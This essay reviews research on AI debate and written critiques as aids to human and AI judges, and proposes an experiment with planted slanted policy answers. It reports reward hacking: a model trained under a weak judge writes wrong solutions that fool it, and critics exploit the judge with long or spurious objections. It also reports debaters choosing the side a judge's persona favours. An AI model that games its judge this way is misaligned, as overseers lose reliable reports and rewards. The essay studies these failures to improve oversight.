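In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI agents by having them debate each other. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

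"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent says the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each objection raises something the judge may not have considered.

Irving and colleagues describe the advantage over ordinary rating in the language of complexity theory. Let H(q, x) be 1 if the judge accepts answer x to question q, and 0 if not. Under ordinary rating, the model only has to find an answer that the judge accepts. If an opponent can then raise an objection y, the model needs an answer that survives every objection:

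∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

The symbols mean "there is an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts". The slanted rent-control answer may pass the first test and fail the second, because one possible objection is that it leaves out what tenants gain. In theory, longer debates between perfect players let a judge with limited time settle far harder questions than the judge could alone. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since neither human judges nor AI players are perfect.

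They also ran a small experiment in which two agents could select evidence but not falsify it. A simple image classifier had to identify handwritten digits from a few pixels. When the agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

But a pixel debate has a right answer, and the theory doesn't fit slant perfectly. An ideal debate follows one line of argument to its end and never lists every relevant consideration, whereas slant depends on the whole list and the weight each item gets. Irving and colleagues suggest having one agent summarise the evidence, as an answer about rent control already does, and letting the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly if the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but they don't know whether it works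 in general. They also worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear, and that a debate may not shift mistaken moral views.

### Could the judge read the text?

Early experiments with people seemed to contradict one another. Several used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues reported that debate did improve accuracy.

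Arnesen and colleagues list three explanations in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Michael's debates lasted until the judge chose to stop, and the judge could question the debaters. The judge also couldn't read the story, while Parrish's judges could look at it briefly.

Later work with AI debaters suggests that how much debate helps depends a lot on whether the judge can read the text. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the story from the judge and found that debate helped. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) cites accuracy of up to 88% for the human judges in that study. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly on tasks, such as mathematics and coding, in which nothing was hidden from the judge.

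| Experiment | What the judge could see | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish, 2022 | The story, for a limited time | Not significantly |
| Michael, 2023 | Only what the debaters quoted or said | Yes |
| Khan, 2024 | Only what the debaters quoted or said | Yes |
| Kenton, 2024 (tasks with nothing hidden) | The same material as the debaters | Not consistently |

So some of debate's benefit comes from giving judges evidence they lack. This suggests that debate could help raters notice slant by omission. A rater who has never heard that rent control helps people keep their homes is in much the same position as a judge who can't read the story. A rater who already knows the main arguments has less to gain.

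The comparison is limited, though, because the debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment could back up their claims by quoting the story, while no single text about rent control would settle whether an argument belongs in the answer.

### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on people with strong prior beliefs, so their study is especially relevant to politics. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. Both groups judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

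Each person gave an initial answer, then spent three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, and could ask questions. The consultant argued for the true answer about half the time. The AI systems could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, but the judges couldn't read the sources. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average. This is how often the judges were right:

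| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both sceptics and mainstream judges. Its lead over consultancy was smaller among sceptics because consultancy made them more accurate and mainstream judges less accurate. The sceptics' 4.7-point lead was not statistically significant.

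One-sided advice in the consultancy sessions also led many judges to abandon right answers. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% of all judges and under 40% of mainstream judges still had the right answer at the end. Overall, mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates.

Debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome. A perfect judge scores 0, and one who always claims to be 50% sure scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, though the judges remained overconfident. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, further above the score for always claiming to be 50% sure.

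The comparison probably overstates debate's advantage. All 51 debate judges had more practice because they had already taken part in consultancy, and the researchers had chosen them for their thoughtful engagement and well-explained reasoning. This selection doesn't explain why accuracy rose during the debates, but less engaged people might have improved less. Preference raters with three minutes per task might not have time to read a whole debate.

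The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of climate claims. It reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects.

Rahman and colleagues also had AI judges assess the COVID-19 debates. Without a persona, GPT-4o scored 69.8%, about the same as people's 70.1%. With personas based on the human judges' backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs, it scored 78.5% when the debaters could see the personas and 77.3% when they couldn't, so most of the improvement didn't depend on tailored arguments. It's unclear why playing a person with possibly mistaken beliefs would make a model more accurate.

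### A larger test with mixed results

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

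Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant. The rise with debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started lower and so had more room to improve. Final accuracy was about nine points higher with debate than with a consultant. Judging from the percentages, roughly 90 people saw a debate and 80 saw a consultant, and chance could easily produce a nine-point difference between groups of that size.

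Pooling people's verdicts also helped. When Carro and colleagues combined individual judgements by majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement. A developer who shows raters a debate should therefore probably collect their votes separately, which is also cheaper.

Debate had much less consistent effects on AI judges. Without any assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. A small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold true or false beliefs, debate made it slightly more accurate if its beliefs were true and less accurate if they were false. These results conflict with Rahman's study, where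 personas succeeded, so giving AI judges beliefs isn't a dependable way to improve them.

When a judge already gets 85% right, a debate can correct fewer mistakes, and a skilful case for the wrong answer can overturn more correct judgments. Well-informed raters could likewise start to doubt a balanced answer after reading a clever attack on it.

### A single critique may be enough

Full debates are expensive to produce and slow to read, so a developer could show the rater one written critique of each answer before the rater chooses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a single critique provided most of debate's benefit. In the study, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable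 difference.

Debate beat consultancy in three of the five model pairings tested. The improvement was 7 to 16 points on a score that averages the judge's accuracy on right and wrong solutions. It came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters for training because rewarding a bad answer teaches the model to repeat it.

The other two pairings showed no benefit. Elasky and colleagues think the difference depends on the critic's ability and on whether the judge checks the critic's claims. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked much less once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony. This explanation is still a hypothesis because there were only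 five pairings.

Both conditions make sense for slant, because the critic has to know the missing argument and the rater has to check that the answer omits it. A hurried rater might trust the critic without checking and mark down a balanced answer for omitting an argument it includes.

Critiques can help people too. Elasky and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), who found that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The AI critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models became better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so a critic that improves may still not keep up with the model it is criticising.

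The simplest alternative is to show the rater the best argument against the answer, without commenting on the answer's quality. This might work, since reading the missing arguments later seemed to undo the effect of a one-sided article in Gehlbach's school experiment. But the counterargument has to be good. Experiments by McKenzie, Lee and Chen suggest that a weak defence of rent control could make the slanted answer look even better.

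### What happens when a critic trains too

In most of these experiments, the models weren't learning from the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested models that were in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is preference training in which an AI judge supplies the reward.

The researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge saw only the solution. In debate training, the same model also wrote a critique of each solution. If the judge gave the solution a score of r, between 0 and 1, the critique earned a reward of 1 − r, apart from penalties for faults such as exceeding the word limit.

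Ordinary training soon taught the model to write wrong solutions that fooled the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model that trained on the correct answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

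The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because political questions have no answer key that a developer could use to decide when to stop training.

This result depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also ruled out some clear explanations. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They cite another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, in which the model became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

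A critic of political answers could do this even more often, because every answer leaves out most of what could be said and the critic could truthfully accuse any of them of omitting something. If raters accepted all such complaints, the model would learn to write long answers that mention every minor argument. Giving raters a critique of both answers would help them compare how serious the omissions are. The developer could also reward the critic for saying that an answer is fair when raters from both sides agree that it is.

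### Questions without an answer key

Most of these experiments scored judges against a known answer. That method doesn't work for a rater's verdict on whether a city should adopt rent control, because the verdict depends partly on values.

Debating a policy question directly could create slant. If two AI systems argue about rent control and the developer rewards the side the rater picks, the model learns to take whichever position raters find more convincing. It would be better to debate whether an answer leaves out something a fair answer would include. The rater can reread the answer to see whether an argument is missing and look up whether its factual claims are true. The rater still has to decide whether the argument is important enough to include, but at least knows it exists.

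*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a less adversarial method, in which AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check. On rent control, the systems might agree that current tenants benefit, but disagree about how it affects newcomers, which is a question of fact, and about how much each group matters, which is a question of values. The rater could then check whether the answer covers all three points.

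The little evidence on debates about subjective questions is less encouraging. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro and colleagues let models choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge's assigned persona, even when it conflicted with their own prior position. If both debaters could choose, a rater who opposes rent control might hear two cases against it, so developers should assign the sides.

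Assigning sides doesn't make the contest equal, because models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. If both debaters are copies of a model that leans against rent control, the one arguing for it may be less persuasive. Judges also favoured the debater who spoke second, but developers can fix that by having both sides write at the same time.

Copies of one model may also share an omission. The effect on training depends on whether the critic's misses are random or consistent. Take the earlier example in which 30% of answers are slanted and read as clearer, and 10% of raters notice the slant unaided. Suppose a critic names the missing argument half the time, and that 60% of the raters who would otherwise have missed the slant then notice it. Suppose also that the critic does no harm to balanced answers. At β = 5, these are the results:

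| Critic | Slanted answers after training |
|---|---|
| No critic | 54% |
| Catches half, always the same kinds of slant | 37% |
| Catches half, at random | 7% |

When a critic misses omitted arguments at random, every kind of slanted answer still loses often enough for training to reduce it. But if the critic always misses the same arguments, answers that omit them keep their advantage and make up nearly all the remaining slant. A mediocre critic whose misses vary could therefore be more useful than a better one that always overlooks, say, housing allowances.

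An opponent can also produce false balance, because a capable model can argue against almost anything. Rahman's mainstream judges sometimes abandoned a correct answer after hearing a debate, and a rater who reads a polished attack on vaccine safety might penalise an answer for omitting those arguments. The instructions should let the critic agree with an answer, as Elasky's did, instead of requiring it to find a fault.

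### Testing it on planted slant

In a direct test, editors would write a balanced answer and a slanted answer to each of several hundred policy questions, matching each pair for length, clarity and accuracy. Half of the slanted answers would favor one side and half the other. Some would omit an argument, while others would rely only on order or wording, since a critic may be better at naming a missing argument than at explaining why a sentence is unfair. People from both sides would check the balanced answers.

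The researchers would randomly assign working preference raters to three groups and ask each rater which answer is better:

| Group | What raters see with the two answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rating | Nothing else |
| Comment on style | A 100-word comment on the writing of each answer |
| Counterargument | A 100-word critique of each answer, including the best argument it leaves out |

The style comments would show whether extra reading and attention help on their own. The critic would not know which answer was slanted. For some questions, a different company's model would write the answers and the critiques, to test for shared omissions. The researchers would also include questions where the evidence clearly favours one side. If counterarguments led raters to reject accurate answers to those questions, the method would be producing false balance.

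To reliably detect a rise from 50% to 55% in how often raters choose the balanced answer, the researchers would need about 1,560 independent votes in each group.

Better votes might still not produce a better model, so the researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's votes, which would need many more comparisons. The reward models would not be given the critiques, so they would have to learn from the answers alone why the slanted ones lost. They might learn to favour answers about rent control that mention tenants' security, but not to mark down an answer about school vouchers that omits an argument. The researchers would therefore measure the reward gap on topics no rater had seen, then train copies of one language model with each reward model and count their slanted answers.
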